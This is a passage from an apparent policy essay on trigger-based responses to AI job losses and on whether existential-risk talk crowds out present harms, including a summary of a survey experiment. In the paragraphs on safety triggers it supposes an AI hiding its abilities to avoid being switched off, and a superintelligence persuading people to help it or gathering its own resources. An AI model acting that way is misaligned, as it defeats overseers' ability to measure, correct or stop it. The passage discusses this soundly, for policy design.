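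Easier movement between occupations would help too. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and Anthropic proposes paying states to recognise one another's licences and shorten the path to qualifying. Brookings reports shortages of nurses and skilled tradespeople, so both truck drivers and bookkeepers could move into those jobs, at least while only modest numbers needed to. The evidence for wage insurance is less consistent. According to Anthropic, American studies suggest that it pays for itself, while studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

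### Policies that wait for a trigger

A government might prefer to wait until it knows the order. If it could then choose the best plan and waiting did not reduce the payoff, its expected payoff in the original table would be 10p + 20(1 − p), which is 13 when p is 0.7. The mixed plan gives 11.1, so knowing the order adds 1.9 units. Waiting would be worse than the mixed plan if the late start reduced the payoff by more than about 15%.

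A trigger can shorten the delay. Lawmakers agree in advance on what the government will do if a measured event happens, and the policy then starts without another vote. A US programme created in 1970 uses triggers to extend unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic says that the programme's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

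Anthropic would still use the unemployment rate as the main trigger for its proposals, because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. At around 5%, it recommends the investment accounts, wage insurance and training. At around 10%, it would add longer benefits, and monthly payments for people whose benefits had run out. It would also support rules that slow how quickly firms replace workers, if the rules applied to every firm. A third tier of proposals covers a world in which most people can no longer rely on work for an income. In June 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.2%, according to Fortune (2026).

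The unemployment rate could rise slowly even if an enormous number of jobs disappeared. Suppose AI replaces a tenth of American workers over five years and none of them finds other work. Unemployment would take about three years to rise from 4.2% to 10%, and nearly 10 million people would have lost their jobs by then. If half of the replaced workers gave up looking for work, official statistics would no longer count them as unemployed. The rate would then reach only about 9.4% after five years, and the 10% trigger would never fire despite the loss of 16 million jobs.

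Dynan and colleagues include a similar effect in their harshest scenario, in which the number of people in work falls by 6% but the unemployment rate rises by only 2 percentage points. Anthropic does recommend watching other signs, including wages and the share of people in the labour force. A trigger based on the share of adults who have jobs would solve this problem, because that share falls when people lose their jobs, whether they look for new work or give up.

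National unemployment is an even worse trigger if driving is automated first. If all 294,000 long-haul truckers most at risk lost their jobs on the same day, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Their support would need its own trigger, such as the number of driverless truck miles in a state.

A recession unrelated to AI could also set off the trigger. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in 2020. This wouldn't be a problem for income support, since people need money whatever the cause, but a recession would be a poor reason to limit firms' use of AI.

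OpenAI proposes a more specific trigger, with extra cash, training and wage insurance starting when "AI-driven disruption" passes a set threshold. But it is hard to measure how much of the disruption AI caused. Brookings reports that some people see recent layoffs at technology companies as a sign of what AI will do, while others accuse the companies of blaming AI for their own over-hiring. Even careful statistics don't fully settle the matter. If Congress set the threshold at a 10-point gap in job growth between the young workers most and least exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' raw figure of 18 points would trigger the payments, but their adjusted figure of 8 would not.

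Alex Bores, a New York politician, has proposed an "AI Dividend", direct payments to Americans that would begin automatically when "clear economic triggers" were met. A tax on AI use and government stakes in AI companies would fund it. In Semafor, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute replied that the idea was premature and too expensive. The triggers partly address his objection, because the government would pay nothing until they were met. But it would then need the money quickly, perhaps before the tax and the stakes had raised enough.

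*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a model in which profits from AI could pay for a basic income worth 11% of national output once AI was five to seven times as productive as today's automation. A government could use this threshold to decide when to start payments, but it depends on the model's assumptions, and the productivity of AI across a whole economy is hard to measure. The country may also be able to afford the payments well before or after people need them.

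Safety rules could have triggers too, such as the ability thresholds that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want. These could take effect too late even if AI improved steadily. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose intelligence, on a scale like IQ, triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, it produces a paper in a minor journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. A rule that applied from 100 would take effect partway through that second year. An AI might also hide its abilities if it expected people to switch it off.

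Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss the optimistic view that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, from refusing to build it to unplugging it. They doubt that these chances would work once a superintelligence exists, because it could persuade people to help it or find resources of its own. If they are right, safety triggers have to fire while the systems still look fairly harmless, so there will be false alarms. Governments can limit the disruption by making the first response small, such as an inspection, and ordering a halt only on stronger evidence.

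### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

The mixed plan scores 9 if driving comes first, only 1 less than the single-occupation plan. This score assumes that a government can prepare for general AI without badly neglecting problems such as biased software and unsafe cars. Critics including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell argue that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from harms that are happening now. If that effect cut the mixed plan's score from 9 to 6, the plan would be best only when p was between 0.67 and 0.78, rather than between 0.44 and 0.93.

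Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep their tone consistent.

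Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. The items about existential risk did make people more worried about it. Belief that AI could cause such a disaster rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If these worries crowded out others, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

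| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after reading about existential risk | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |

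The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, about three would have looked true by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

Only the fall in seriousness ratings in May supports the critics, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The reported figures for June imply a 95% range for the change of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's very unlikely. Each person rated one immediate harm in May but all of them in June, so the experiments weren't identical. Even so, the results are good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people care less about immediate harms. In every group in June, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

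Unlike a survey respondent, who can worry more about one problem without giving up anything else, a legislature has to divide limited time and money. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence has one month less for hiring software, and an agency that recruits a specialist in dangerous models may not be able to afford one in road safety. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read five short items, while lawmakers hear from lobbyists, donors and experts for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

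In Britain, a House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of extinction distract them from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Swoboda and colleagues looked at what political leaders had done and concluded that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

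These examples show that governments kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. To test that better, researchers would need to track committee hearings, agency staff and research grants over several years, and compare places where the fear of extinction became prominent with places where it didn't. They would also need to check the reason for each change. For example, the EU postponed its rules on hiring software mainly because technical standards were unfinished, although the delay looks like crowding out.
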